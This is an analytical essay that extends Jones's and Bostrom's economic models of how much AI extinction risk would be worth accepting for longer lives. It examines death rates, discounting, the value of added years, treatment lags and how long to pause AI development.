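Moving from the lowest starting death rate to the highest raises the tolerable risk by about 15 percentage points for a halving and about 30 points for the larger fall. The starting rate matters for a halving because of discounting. Without discounting, and leaving growth aside, halving the death rate would double life expectancy and justify a 50% risk in every row. With discounting, a halving helps more when later years count for less mainly because of deaths rather than the discount rate.

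The best starting death rate depends on its purpose. For measuring the years that people now alive could gain or lose, 2.5% fits best. If the planner also counts everyone born later, a better rate is nearer to one divided by life expectancy at birth, which is 1.4% for the world and about 1.3% for the United States. For counting the people who would die during a short delay, the right rate is deaths per head, and 2.5% would badly overstate the number.

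### Varying only the size of the fall

To isolate the effect of the size of the fall, the table keeps Jones's starting death rate of 1% and all his other inputs. Jones published the results for no fall and for a halving. The other rows apply his formula to different death rates, with the same curvature of 2 and 10% growth.

| Fall in the death rate | Death rate after AI | Life expectancy | Tolerable risk |
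|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 100 years | 4.9% |
| 10% | 0.9% | 111 years | 9.7% |
| 25% | 0.75% | 133 years | 17.0% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 200 years | 29.0% |
| 75% | 0.25% | 400 years | 41.0% |
| 93% | 0.07% | 1,400 years | 49.6% |
| 100% | 0 | unlimited | 53.0% |

The tolerable risk rises almost linearly with the share of ordinary deaths that AI prevents, by about 4.8 percentage points for each tenth. At a curvature of 3, it ranges from 1.9% to 51.1%, with nearly the same slope.

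Life expectancy rises more and more steeply as the death rate falls, which makes the extreme cases look more important than they are. Going from 400 to 1,400 years adds less than nine percentage points of tolerable risk, while the first 11 years gained add almost five. With a 1% discount rate, most of the extra thousand years are too far in the future to count for much. Whether AI would let people live for 1,400 years or forever changes the result by only about three points.

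Most of the practical disagreement is over whether AI would cut death rates by nothing, by half, or by something in between, and the tolerable extinction risk changes sixfold across that range. To justify a 20% extinction risk, for example, AI would have to prevent about 31% of ordinary deaths from the day it is deployed. A modeller who is unsure whether the cut would be 10% or 50% cannot say whether the tolerable risk is nearer 10% or 30%, however carefully they set the other inputs.

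### What "halving the death rate" means when people age

Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy only if the rate is the same at every age. Real death rates rise steeply with age, so people who escape one cause of death in their eighties soon die of another. In *Life with hazard ratios*, the science blogger Dynomight uses a rule of thumb to estimate that halving American men's risk of death at every age would add only about nine years to their life expectancy of 75.8 years. Demographers measure how sensitive life expectancy is to such changes using life-table entropy. As defined in *Cross-sectional Average Length of Life Entropy (ℋCAL)*, it equals 1 when death rates are the same at all ages and 0 when everyone dies at the same age. Dynomight puts it at about 0.15 in rich countries today, so a 1% cut in death rates raises life expectancy by only about 0.15%. Curing one disease adds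 even less. The post cites a 1977 paper in which the demographer Nathan Keyfitz estimated that a cure for cancer, then responsible for 18% of deaths, would add 2.3 years.

Jones's scenario is therefore much more ambitious than it sounds. An increase from 75.8 to about 85 years is proportionally the same as one from 100 to 112, which requires a constant death rate to fall by only 11%. In Jones's model, this gives a tolerable risk of 10%, of which faster growth alone would justify 4.9%. If medicine halved everyone's present risk of dying, the relevant figure would be 10%, not 29%.

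The cures that Jones mentions would also fall well short of the doubling of life expectancy that he assumes. If curing cancer adds two or three years, curing heart disease as well would still leave most of the gap. By Dynomight's rule, a doubling would require death rates at every age to fall by a factor of several hundred, although the rule is meant for modest changes and may not hold for one this large. Slowing or reversing ageing seems a more plausible route, because it would keep the risk of death from climbing with age.

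Bostrom's main case assumes that treatments keep everyone at the risk level of a 20-year-old. A constant death rate would then be a fairly accurate description of life after AI, though still a poor one of life today. His smaller case avoids the problem with the label because he states the gain directly as 20 years. Modelers would do well to choose a life expectancy first and work back to the death rate. People can judge whether 20 more years is plausible much more easily than they can judge a fall in a constant death rate, which no real population has.

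### A forecast to compare with the assumptions

None of the values so far comes from a forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports a forecast from a survey in June and July 2026. The institute asked a standing panel of experts to predict American life expectancy under different assumptions about how fast AI advances by 2030. Life expectancy is now 79 years. The median expert expected it to reach 85 by 2100 if AI progress is slow and 95 if progress is rapid.

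The two life expectancies can be put into the models as constant death rates of 1/85 and 1/95 a year. Without discounting, the tolerable risk is 1 − 85/95, or about 10%. At a net discount rate of 1%, the shortcut formula gives about 6%.

The panel also expected rapid progress to raise growth in advanced economies from about 2% a year in recent decades to 5% by 2050. With this faster growth and a curvature of 2, Jones's formula gives a justifiable extinction risk of 8.9%. That is less than a third of the risk that Jones's assumptions justify, mainly because the panel expected a much smaller health gain.

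Even these figures are too high for people alive today. In the forecast, the ten-year difference builds up gradually over the rest of the century, and most of today's adults will have died by 2100, but the formula applies all of it from the first day. The forecast is also for period life expectancy, which is how long people would live on average if one year's death rates applied throughout their lives, so it doesn't imply that any actual generation would gain ten years.

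The comparison may also understate the tolerable risk. The experts expect life expectancy to rise by six years even if AI progress is slow, and a planner who never deployed advanced AI might give up some of that gain. If American life expectancy stayed at 79 without AI, the undiscounted tolerable risk for reaching 95 would be about 17%.

The forecast covers only the United States, and many panel members expected richer people to gain most. The Forecasting Research Institute reports worldwide predictions for deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria. The median expert expected these diseases to kill 500,000 people in 2050 with rapid AI progress and 1.65 million with slow progress. The difference, more than a million deaths a year, is less than 2% of current deaths from all causes. Many of the forecasters doubted that new treatments would be decisive in the near term, because poverty and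 weak health systems keep these deaths high.

The survey also gives little support to Bostrom's higher quality weights. Average life satisfaction worldwide was 5.44 on a scale from 0 to 10 in 2025, and most median forecasts for 2040 were only 5.5 to 5.6, even with rapid progress. The panel did not expect people to rate their lives as nearly twice as good. However, the scale was not designed to compare life with death, so a small change on it need not mean a small change in the value of a year.

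Treating death rates as constant distorts the result less here than it did for the halving, because the forecast already gives life expectancies. If everyone instead lived to exactly 85 without the fall in death rates and exactly 95 with it, the discounted tolerable risk from birth would be 6.6%, close to the 6% from constant rates.

A bigger difficulty is that these forecasts are medians, while the planner in the models needs an average over all possible outcomes. Suppose there is a 90% chance that rapid progress leads to a life expectancy of 95 and a 10% chance that it leads to Bostrom's 1,400. The median is still 95, but the average is about 225. This raises the tolerable risk from 10% to 62% without discounting, but only from 6% to 14% at a 1% discount rate. Anyone who uses the panel's figures should also state how likely they think radical life extension is, since even a small chance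 of it can affect the result more than the median forecast does.

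## Weighing years that lie far in the future

A life expectancy of 1,400 years is 35 times as long as one of 40 years, but it may not be worth 35 times as much. A planner may discount for time, giving later years less weight. People may also value each further year less once they can already expect many. For someone born 300 years from now, discounting reduces the weight of the whole life, including childhood, while the falling value of further years leaves the first decades at full weight.

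### Discounting and the size of the fall

The shortcut formula, (m0 − m1)/(r + m0), gives the tolerable risk for any discount rate and medical gain. The table uses a starting death rate of 1% and leaves out extra consumption.

| Fall in the death rate | r = 0 | r = 1% | r = 1.5% | r = 3% | r = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 5% | 4% | 2.5% | 1.7% |
| 25% | 25% | 12.5% | 10% | 6.3% | 4.2% |
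| 50% | 50% | 25% | 20% | 12.5% | 8.3% |
| 75% | 75% | 37.5% | 30% | 18.8% | 12.5% |
| 100% | 100% | 50% | 40% | 25% | 16.7% |

Each column equals the first one multiplied by m0/(r + m0), which is one half at a 1% discount rate and one quarter at 3%. Raising the rate from 1% to 3% therefore halves the tolerable risk, as would halving the assumed medical gain.

Discounting a person's future welfare at 3% a year has the same effect on its total value as a 3% chance each year that the planner stops counting it. If the death rate is 1%, ordinary death would come before that cutoff for only one person in four. AI can prevent ordinary deaths but not the discounting, so even abolishing ordinary death would justify an extinction risk of at most 25%.

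The columns for high discount rates depend heavily on the assumption of a constant death rate. If everyone instead lived exactly 100 years without AI and exactly 200 years with it, the tolerable risk from birth would be 26.9% at a 1% discount rate, close to the 25% in the table. At 3% it would be only 4.7%, compared with 12.5% in the table. With a constant death rate, many people die young, and AI starts preventing those deaths at once. With fixed lifespans, all the added years are at least a century away, and a 3% rate gives them very little weight. Most people in rich countries die old, so fixed lifespans are the more realistic assumption for newborns there.

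### A life of 1,400 years at different discount rates

Bostrom tests pure time preference rates of 1.5%, 3% and 5%. At 3%, a year of life 23 years from now counts half as much as a year of life now, and one 200 years from now counts about 0.25% as much.

The next table applies these rates, and Jones's 1%, to Bostrom's starting point of 40 remaining years. The second and third columns give the value of each life in present years.

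| Discount rate | Value of 40 years left | Value of 1,400 years left | Tolerable risk for 1,400 years | Tolerable risk for 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 1,400 | 97.1% | 33.3% |
| 1% | 28.6 | 93.3 | 69.4% | 23.8% |
| 1.5% | 25.0 | 63.6 | 60.7% | 20.8% |
| 3% | 18.2 | 32.6 | 44.2% | 15.2% |
| 5% | 13.3 | 19.7 | 32.4% | 11.1% |

Bostrom does not list these discounted thresholds, but his published results are consistent with them. He gives the best decision for extinction risks of 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% and 99%, including for a case in which safety research makes no progress. Waiting has no benefit in that case, so the choice is effectively between launching now and never launching. Without discounting, the best decision in his model is to launch at a 95% risk and never to launch at 99%. The best decision changes from launching to never launching between 50% and 80% at a 1.5%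 discount rate, and between 20% and 50% at 3% or 5%.

The 97% figure therefore applies only to people with no time preference. A modest discount rate lowers it to between a third and two thirds. At a 3% rate, the risk for a 20-year gain falls by a similar proportion, from 33.3% to 15.2%.

At 3%, replacing 1,400 years with unlimited life raises the tolerable risk only from 44.2% to 45.5%. A reader of the paper's online version objected that a million or a billion years would have been just as reasonable. Bostrom replied that he had picked the number "somewhat arbitrarily". He added that his fuller models, which include discounting and a falling value of further years, do not always favour immediate launch even if people could live for a billion years.

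### Jones's result for a planner who cares about the distant future

A lower discount rate gives more weight to future generations, and extinction would prevent all of them from existing. Jones found that a planner who uses a lower rate should accept less risk if AI brings only growth, but not if it also lengthens lives. He lowered the net discount rate from 1% to −0.45% and recalculated the tolerable risk for an AI that makes consumption infinite immediately.

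| Curvature (γ) | r = 1%, death rate stays at 1% | r = 1%, death rate falls to 0.5% | r = −0.45%, death rate stays at 1% | r = −0.45%, death rate falls to 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 93.4% | 95.1% | 91.0% | 99.2% |
| 2 | 7.1% | 30.4% | 3.1% | 91.2% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 26.9% | 0.9% | 91.0% |

With no medical gain, the tolerable risk falls by more than half when γ is 2 or 3. If r + m fell to zero, the tolerable risk would too. AI only brings forward gains that ordinary growth would eventually deliver, whereas extinction removes every later year. As distant years gain weight, the permanent loss outweighs the temporary benefit. Jones compares this with longtermism, the view that future generations deserve great weight, which William MacAskill argues for in *What We Owe the Future*.

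Halving the death rate reverses the result. At r = −0.45%, the sum r + m is 0.55% without AI and 0.05% with it. A lasting stream of welfare is worth 1/(r + m) years of present welfare, which is 182 years without AI and 2,000 with it, eleven times as much. A one-in-eleven chance of the larger total is worth as much as the smaller total, so the tolerable risk is about 91%. At r = 1%, the two totals were only 50 and 66.7 years.

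Jones chose −0.45% because it keeps r + m1 just above zero. As that sum approaches zero, total welfare with AI grows without limit, while total welfare without AI stays finite because the death rate is higher without AI. His results for 10% growth are almost the same, since nearly all of the difference comes from the death rate.

### Birth and death rates that never change

The 90% figure depends on a very narrow range of discount rates. By the shortcut formula, halving the death rate justifies an extinction risk of 50% at r = 0, 67% at −0.25%, 83% at −0.4% and 98% at −0.49%. At −0.5% the total with AI becomes infinite, and the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction. The total also becomes infinite at r = −0.45% if AI cuts the death rate by 55% instead of 50%.

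A tiny medical gain can produce equally extreme answers. Suppose AI lowers the death rate from 1% to 0.99%, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 101. At r = −0.989%, the tolerable risk is again 91%. Few people would accept a 91% chance of extinction for one more year of life, so the result must come from something other than the value of medicine.

At r = −0.45%, most of the gain from AI comes from a larger future population. Because r subtracts the birth rate, it can be negative. If the planner does not discount, r = −0.45% means a birth rate of 0.45%. Deaths still exceed births, so the population halves every 126 years without AI and about every 1,390 years with it. The total future years of life per person now alive rise from 182 to 2,000. People alive today live only 100 of the 1,818 extra years, and people who would otherwise never have been born live the rest.

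Jones argues that the fixed birth rate is not important, because his example with a fixed number of births still justifies a risk of up to 50%. However, that example does not justify a risk above 90%.

If AI doubles the lifespan of every future generation, the benefit and the loss from extinction both grow in proportion to the number of generations. A more patient planner gives more weight to both, so patience alone is no reason to reject AI because of the extinction risk.

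Even this conclusion assumes that medicine would never achieve the same gain without AI. In Jones's model, the economy keeps growing by 2% a year if the planner refuses AI, but the death rate stays at 1% forever. Suppose ordinary research would also halve the death rate, but only after 100 years. By the shortcut's method, the tolerable risk at r = −0.45% falls from 91% to about 38%. With a fixed number of births and no discounting, it falls towards zero, because AI now offers only a temporary benefit in exchange for a permanent risk. At r = 1%, the tolerable risk falls only from 25% to about 22%.

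Concern for the long term therefore supports the gamble if advanced AI is the only route to longer lives, and undermines it if there are others. A modeller who uses a discount rate near or below zero needs to forecast ordinary medicine over many centuries. With a rate of 1% or more, that forecast matters much less.

### When each further year adds less

All the calculations so far value a person's five-hundredth year as much as their fiftieth, apart from its date. Bostrom questions this with a coin flip that doubles a person's remaining lifespan on heads and kills them immediately on tails. The flip leaves their expected remaining years unchanged, so if only expected years mattered, any small bonus would make it worth taking. Bostrom thinks most people would refuse, and that they might still refuse if heads also brought $10,000 or an additional year of life.

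He represents this reluctance with a curved function over quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), a unit from health economics in which a year in full health counts as one and a year in worse health counts as less. The value of x QALYs is proportional to x^(1 − 0.26), or x^0.74. The parameter 0.26 is separate from Jones's γ, which describes the falling value of consumption within a year. Doubling the length of a life therefore makes it only 67% more valuable, and 1,400 years are worth about 14 times as much as 40 years.

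For an immediate now-or-never choice without discounting, the tolerable risk becomes

δ* = 1 − (years left without AI/years left with AI)^0.74

The curve lowers the tolerable risk from 97.1% to 92.8% for 1,400 years of life, and from 33.3% to 25.9% for 60 years. A person with this preference would refuse a coin flip between death and twice as many remaining years, because that gain justifies only a 40% risk of death, not 50%. Someone with 40 years left would accept the flip only if heads gave them about 102 years instead of 80.

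### Where the exponent comes from

Bostrom takes his exponent from research on how people trade length of life against health. He reports that estimates typically lie between 0.65 and 0.85, and uses 0.74 as his medium case. The blog Healthcare Economist attributes a similar figure, about 0.75, to the health economist Bleichrodt, whose work Bostrom also cites.

The low end of the range comes from Abellán-Perpiñán and Pinto-Prades (2006), in *Towards a better QALY model*. They valued 43 chronic conditions using time trade-off questions, which ask how many years in full health would be as good as a longer period in poor health. They then tried to predict people's answers about lives in which health changes over time. A power function, the type Bostrom uses, predicted these answers better than a straight line or an exponential curve, and the best exponent was 0.65.

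Other research gives values well outside Bostrom's range. *Quality-Adjusted Life-Years without Constant Proportionality* reports an online survey of 5,367 people, each of whom made 30 to 40 choices between a longer life with health problems and a shorter one without them. The estimated exponent was 0.415, which implies a much sharper fall in the value of later years than Bostrom's values do.

*Prospect theory in the health domain* (2013), by contrast, measured both how people value length of life and how they respond to probabilities, and found that the value of gained years was almost proportional to their number. People were still reluctant to gamble, but pessimism about the odds could explain this. On this reading, people refuse Bostrom's coin because they treat a 50% chance of death as if it were higher, and a planner working with the true probabilities would have no reason to use a curve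 for the value of added years.

| Exponent | Basis | Doubled lifespan | 40 years to 60 | 40 years to 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every year counts equally | 50.0% | 33.3% | 97.1% |
| 0.85 | Top of Bostrom's range | 44.5% | 29.2% | 95.1% |
| 0.74 | Bostrom's medium case | 40.1% | 25.9% | 92.8% |
| 0.65 | Abellán-Perpiñán and Pinto-Prades | 36.3% | 23.2% | 90.1% |
| 0.415 | *Quality-Adjusted Life-Years without Constant Proportionality* | 25.0% | 15.5% | 77.1% |

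Within Bostrom's range, the curve matters much less than the discount rate. A 3% discount rate lowers the tolerable risk for 1,400 years to 44%. The curve alone would give the same result only with an exponent of about 0.16, far below any of these estimates. But an exponent of 0.415 halves the tolerable risk for a doubled lifespan, exactly as a 1% discount rate does in the first table.

The pessimism explanation can't account for the 0.415, because that survey's choices involved no gambles, but impatience might. The extra years in a longer life come later, so people who simply care less about the distant future would seem to value each further year less than the one before. Bostrom applies his exponent to years that he has already discounted, while the estimates he cites are for undiscounted length of life, so he could be counting impatience twice. Whether he is depends on whether the source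 of the exponent separated impatience from the falling value of extra years.

None of this research provides much evidence about living for centuries, because the participants judged lives of ordinary length. The models extend the fitted curve far beyond those lengths.

### How Bostrom's appendix applies the curve

The calculations above apply the curve to expected years. Bostrom's Appendix D instead applies it to a person's total discounted QALYs under each outcome of the launch, then averages the results, weighted by the probabilities of disaster and success. The total includes only the QALYs before the launch if it ends in disaster, and also those after it if it succeeds.

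This order matters when the launch is some years away. A person who has already had some good years loses less in a disaster, and the curve then affects the decision less. If the launch is immediate, there are no earlier years to count, so the appendix's method reduces to the formula above, with discounted years in place of undiscounted ones. At a 3% discount rate and unchanged quality of life, the formula gives a tolerable risk of 35%, compared with 44% without the curve.

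The appendix still makes one approximation, averaging over the possible ages of death from ordinary causes before applying the curve. Without discounting, this doesn't change the now-or-never result, because a constant death rate spreads lifespans around their average in the same proportions whether that average is 40 years or 1,400. At a 3% discount rate, applying the curve to each possible lifespan instead would raise the 35% to about 37%.

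Bostrom also tries an exponential curve, on which each further discounted QALY is worth 0.4% less than the one before. Applying the same curve to undiscounted years would, for one person, be identical to discounting at 0.4% a year. The tolerable risks would be 83.7% for 1,400 years and 28.7% for 60 years. The exponential curve also caps the value of a life, however long, whereas under the power curve a longer life is always worth more.

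An even stronger view is that a life is essentially complete at about 70 and that living much longer adds little. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" stance. If it were right, a 1,400-year life would lose most of its value, and the only remaining gains would be better years and fewer early deaths. Bostrom rejects the stance, arguing that people associate great age with illness, loneliness and lost abilities, and that the intuition would weaken if treatments restored youth. This is a reasonable objection to giving little value to all years after 70, but it doesn't show that the eighth century of a healthy life would be worth as much as the first.

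### Better years as well as more of them

AI may also improve the quality of each year, from a weight of q0 to one of q1. With discounting, Bostrom's now-or-never rule for that case becomes

δ* = 1 − (q0/q1) × (r + m1)/(r + m0)

The formula multiplies quality by length, a simplification that health economists also make. Even the more general QALY model, which allows a curved function of time, assumes that the value of a health state does not depend on how long it lasts (Abellan 2024). A 1988 test by Miyamoto and Eraker, described by Healthcare Economist, supported treating quality and length as independent. But when the lifespans in question were short, about a quarter of the participants would not give up any time for better health.

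Discounting greatly reduces the value of added years but affects improvements in quality less, because they begin at once. The tolerable risk stays above 1 − q0/q1 at any discount rate, which is 50% if life becomes twice as good. At a 3% rate, doubling quality raises the tolerable risk for a 1,400-year life from 44% to 72%, whereas without discounting it adds less than two percentage points. Anyone who discounts at 3% or more therefore needs to justify the quality weight as carefully as the fall in the death rate.

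Better health alone may not justify a weight of 2. Bostrom cites a 1998 study by Tsevat and colleagues of hospital patients aged 80 and over as evidence that very old people still value their lives highly. More than two thirds of the patients would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. For them, a year in excellent health was worth at most 12/11 of a year in their present condition, an improvement of about 9%. A quality weight of 12/11 would raise the 44% only to 49%. A larger weight would have to include other benefits, such as new abilities or a much better society.

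Each further increase in the quality weight raises the tolerable risk by less. In a now-or-never comparison, this is because the tolerable risk cannot exceed 100%. When the planner can wait for safety research, the limit is lower. The last column below gives the highest risk at which launching immediately is best in Bostrom's model, if research removes 10% of the remaining extinction risk each year. Both columns assume a 3% discount rate, 40 remaining years of life without AI and 1,400 with it, and no curve over life-years.

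| Quality of life after AI | Tolerable risk, now or never | Highest risk for immediate launch when waiting is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Same as today | 44.2% | 15.1% |
| Twice as good | 72.1% | 24.7% |
| Ten times as good | 94.4% | 32.4% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 34.3% |

The last column equals the now-or-never figure multiplied by (m0 + r)/(m0 + r + s), where s is the rate at which research reduces the risk. The value of s is about 10.5%, the continuous equivalent of a 10% yearly reduction, so the multiplier is 0.343. Improving life after AI raises the now-or-never figure towards 100% but does not change the multiplier.

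If life after AI is so good that the years before it hardly matter, the main effects of a short delay are that people lose value at a rate of 5.5% a year, through death and discounting, and that a successful launch becomes more likely. Both effects are proportional to how good life after AI would be, so its quality cancels out when they are compared. However good that life would be, it therefore cannot justify launching immediately at a risk of 50% if a year's research would remove a tenth of that risk.

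## Setting the dates: when the health gain arrives and what waiting costs

In every calculation so far, the death rate falls on the day the planner deploys AI, and in most of them a decision not to deploy is permanent. In practice, new treatments take time to develop and reach people, and a planner who holds AI back this year can still deploy it later. A delay in the health gain lowers the tolerable risk moderately. The option to wait lowers it much more, as long as safety research is still reducing the danger.

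### A health gain that arrives late

Suppose AI either kills everyone on the day it is deployed or cuts the death rate from m0 to m1 after T years. Until then, people die at the old rate. This calculation leaves out extra consumption.

Without AI, a person's future is worth 1/(r + m0) present years. If deployment succeeds, the first T years are the same as they would have been without AI. Anyone still alive at the end of them has a future worth 1/(r + m1). The chance of dying before then and the discounting over those years together multiply that later value by e^(−(r+m0)T), so total value after success is

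[1 − e^(−(r+m0)T)]/(r + m0) + e^(−(r+m0)T)/(r + m1)

Putting this into the usual rule, δ* = 1 − U0/U1, gives

δ* = 1 − 1/[1 + e^(−(r+m0)T) × ((r + m0)/(r + m1) − 1)]

With no lag, this reduces to the shortcut formula. The table applies it to a starting death rate of 1% and to people with 40 years left.

| Lag before the death rate falls | 1% rate halved, r = 1% | 1% rate falls to zero, r = 1% | 40 years left become 1,400, no discounting | 40 years left become 1,400, r = 3% |
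|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 50.0% | 97.1% | 44.2% |
| 10 years | 21.4% | 45.0% | 96.4% | 31.3% |
| 20 years | 18.3% | 40.1% | 95.4% | 20.8% |
| 50 years | 10.9% | 26.9% | 90.7% | 4.8% |

A lag of T years multiplies the odds of extinction that the planner would accept, δ*/(1 − δ*), by e^(−(r+m0)T). These odds halve with every 35 years of lag when r and m0 are both 1%, but with every 13 years when m0 is 2.5% and r is 3%. Without discounting, a lag of 20 years barely changes the result for a 1,400-year life. Although 39% of people would die before the treatments arrived, the survivors would gain so many years that the average would stay high.

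Jones's 29.0% also includes faster growth. With a curvature of 2, his formula gives 22.6% if growth still rises to 10% at once but the halving of death rates takes 20 years to arrive, and 15.5% if it takes 50 years.

The health gain would probably build up gradually. If the death rate falls in a straight line from 1% to 0.5% over 40 years, the tolerable risk is 18.6%, almost the same as for a single drop after 20 years. Modellers can therefore use the midpoint of a gradual change as the lag. The ten-year gain in the expert forecast justified a risk of about 6% when all of it came on the first day. Spreading the gain evenly over the years to 2100 lowers that risk to below 3%.

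The formula assumes a constant death rate, so for most people it misstates the loss from a delay, overstating it for the young and understating it for the old. A 30-year-old who would otherwise live to exactly 80 loses nothing if a treatment comes in 20 years instead of today, provided it works as well on a 50-year-old. Most people who are now 85 would not live to receive it.

### How long the lag might be

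Bostrom expects medical breakthroughs made shortly before superintelligence to lower death rates only slowly, because treatments must pass clinical trials and then reach people around the world. He gives no figures for either step. In his models, however, the death rate falls immediately after a successful launch.

A superintelligence might design treatments far faster than human researchers can, but trials would still have to run long enough to reveal late side effects, and factories and clinics would still have to make and deliver the treatments. Proving that an anti-ageing treatment adds decades of life could take decades, unless regulators accept earlier signs that it works.

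Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, offers an optimistic case. *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom's critique of Amodei and Bostrom, describes Amodei's vision as a century of scientific progress in a decade. At that speed, a treatment that would otherwise be 100 years away would take ten years to develop, and one 50 years away would take five, with rollout adding more time to both. A lag of ten years therefore seems a reasonable starting point even for someone optimistic about AI, with 20 years or more as an alternative. Poor countries may wait longest, since new drugs do not fix poverty or weak health systems.

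### When another year of waiting pays

Suppose the planner can launch now at an extinction risk of P, or wait a year while safety research lowers that risk by f. The planner will launch eventually, so the comparison is between two launch dates.

Let W be the value of a person's future after a successful launch, which is 1/(r + m1). Launching now is worth (1 − P) × W. Waiting gives everyone one more year under present conditions and raises the chance of a successful launch by f, which adds about f × W. But death and discounting reduce the value of the postponed launch by a share r + m0, a loss of (r + m0) × (1 − P) × W. Waiting is better when the year lived and the added safety are together worth more than this loss. Dividing everything by W gives the rule:

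f > (m0 − m1) − P × (r + m0)

The first term, m0 − m1, is the yearly chance of a death that successful AI would have prevented. The second term lowers the bar because a dangerous launch is worth less, so less is lost by postponing it. The heart patient has 40 years left, and the treatment gives 60 years but carries a 20% risk. The bar is then a third of a percentage point, and the better surgeon cuts the risk by a full point, so the patient should wait.

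The next table shows how many percentage points a year's research must take off the extinction risk to justify waiting.

| Extinction risk today | Death rate 2.5% to 0.07%, r = 3% | Death rate 2.5% to 1.25%, r = 3% | Death rate 1% to 0.5%, r = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.37 | 1.20 | 0.48 |
| 10% | 1.88 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 20% | 1.33 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 40% | 0.23 | below zero | below zero |

When the risk is 10% and AI would give people 1,400 years of life, the planner needs the risk to fall by about 1.9 percentage points a year to justify waiting. If AI would only halve the same starting death rate, the planner needs a fall of 0.7 points a year, because people lose less by waiting for a smaller health gain.

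Where the bar is below zero, the planner should hold off even if research is achieving nothing, because never launching is better than launching at that risk. The bar reaches zero exactly at the tolerable risk from the now-or-never comparison, so the rule can also take this form:

f > (r + m0) × (δ* − P)

This version also works when the health gain arrives late, if we use the lower δ* from the delayed-gain formula. With a 1,400-year life, a 3% discount rate and a health gain that arrives ten years after launch, the bar at a 10% risk falls from 1.9 points to 1.2.

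### How long to wait

In Bostrom's basic timing model, research removes a fixed share of the remaining extinction risk each year. If s is the continuous rate of that decline, the risk falls by s × P a year. The planner waits until the risk has dropped to

P* = (m0 − m1)/(r + m0 + s)

Starting from a risk of P0, this takes (1/s) × ln(P0/P*) years. If P0 is already below P*, the planner launches at once. With r set to zero, the formula is identical to the one in Bostrom's Appendix A, and his Appendix B adds discounting in the same way. (He writes r for the rate of safety progress and ρ for the discount rate.)

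The table gives his optimal waits for a health gain from 40 remaining years to 1,400, with no improvement in the quality of life.

| Share of risk removed each year | Discount rate | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today | 95% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | none | none | none | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 1% | 3% | none | none | 29.1 years | 75.8 years | 92.9 years |
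| 10% | 0 | none | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 10% | 3% | none | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years | 17.4 years |
| 50% | 0 | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 50% | 3% | 7.5 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 0 or 3% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(The online version of the paper has 14.3 years where this table has 31.4. A reader who recreated the table spotted the misprint, and the formula confirms the correction.)

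Waits are short when research is very fast, because the risk soon becomes small. They are also short when research is very slow and the risk is moderate, because waiting barely reduces the risk. The longest waits come from a high starting risk and slow but steady progress. Discounting lengthens waits because it reduces the value of a very long life.

The recommended wait gets shorter as time passes, because the risk keeps falling towards P*, which does not change from year to year. After one year of a three-year wait, the formula gives a wait of two years. One reader had worried that the planner would never launch, arguing that because the model includes only the people alive at the time, it would give the same three-year delay again the next year.

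Bostrom does see ways real decision-makers might delay forever. People who discount the next few days very steeply might put off the launch each time the date arrived. A group of mostly healthy, middle-aged leaders might also prefer to wait a few decades, and their equally healthy successors might make the same choice.

### How the health gain changes the wait

Bostrom's timing tables all assume a successful launch gives people 1,400 years of life. In the next table, extinction risk always starts at 20% and research always removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, but the death rates vary.

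| Death rate without AI | Death rate after AI | Risk at launch, no discounting | Wait, no discounting | Risk at launch, r = 3% | Wait, r = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.07% | 18.6% | 8 months | 15.1% | 2.6 years |
| 2.5% | 1.25% | 9.6% | 7.0 years | 7.8% | 8.9 years |
| 2.5% | 1.7% | 6.4% | 10.8 years | 5.2% | 12.8 years |
| 1% | 0.5% | 4.3% | 14.5 years | 3.4% | 16.7 years |

Without discounting, the wait is eight months if AI cuts the death rate to nearly zero and seven years if AI halves it. If AI adds only 20 years of life (the third row), the wait is almost 11 years.

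The last row uses Jones's death rates. At his 1% discount rate, the planner would launch after about 15 years, at a risk of 4.0%. If the only choice were to launch now or never, the same planner would accept a risk of 25%. Accepting 25% in that case doesn't justify launching at 25% while research is still making steady progress.

### Which death rate to use for a pause

Bostrom's starting death rate of 2.5% a year fits people's remaining life expectancy, but it is too high for timing decisions. The now-or-later rule depends on how many people die during the wait, so it should use deaths per head of population, which is about 0.75% a year.

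This doesn't contradict the use of 2.5% in a now-or-never comparison, which depends on how many years people would have if AI never came. In a now-or-later comparison, AI comes either way. If it rejuvenates everyone still alive, each death during the wait means the loss of one post-launch life, and how long the survivors would have lived without AI makes no difference.

The wait depends heavily on the assumed death rate. With a 20% risk, 10% yearly progress, no discounting and 1,400 years of life after success, the wait is eight months at a death rate of 2.5% and 11.4 years at 0.75%. The exact answer is a little lower than 11.4 years because the death rate of people now alive would rise slowly as they aged, but even a 1% rate gives 8.6 years. With a 3% discount rate, lowering the death rate from 2.5% to 0.75% lengthens the wait from 2.6 years to 13.6.

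The correction matters less when research is fast. If research removes half of the remaining risk each year, the wait without discounting increases only from 2.6 to 4.4 years. Still, Bostrom's finding that delays should usually be short depends partly on a death rate more than three times the real one.

A simpler estimate from informal debate about pausing AI rightly starts from the death rate. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, about 0.7% of the world's population died each year. If AI could have saved all of those people, a one-year pause would have to lower the extinction risk by about 0.7 percentage points to save as many existing people as die because of the delay. The rule above gives nearly the same answer. With a death rate of 0.75%, a 1,400-year life after success and no discounting, the required reduction is 0.67 percentage points at a 1% extinction risk and 0.60 at a 10% risk.

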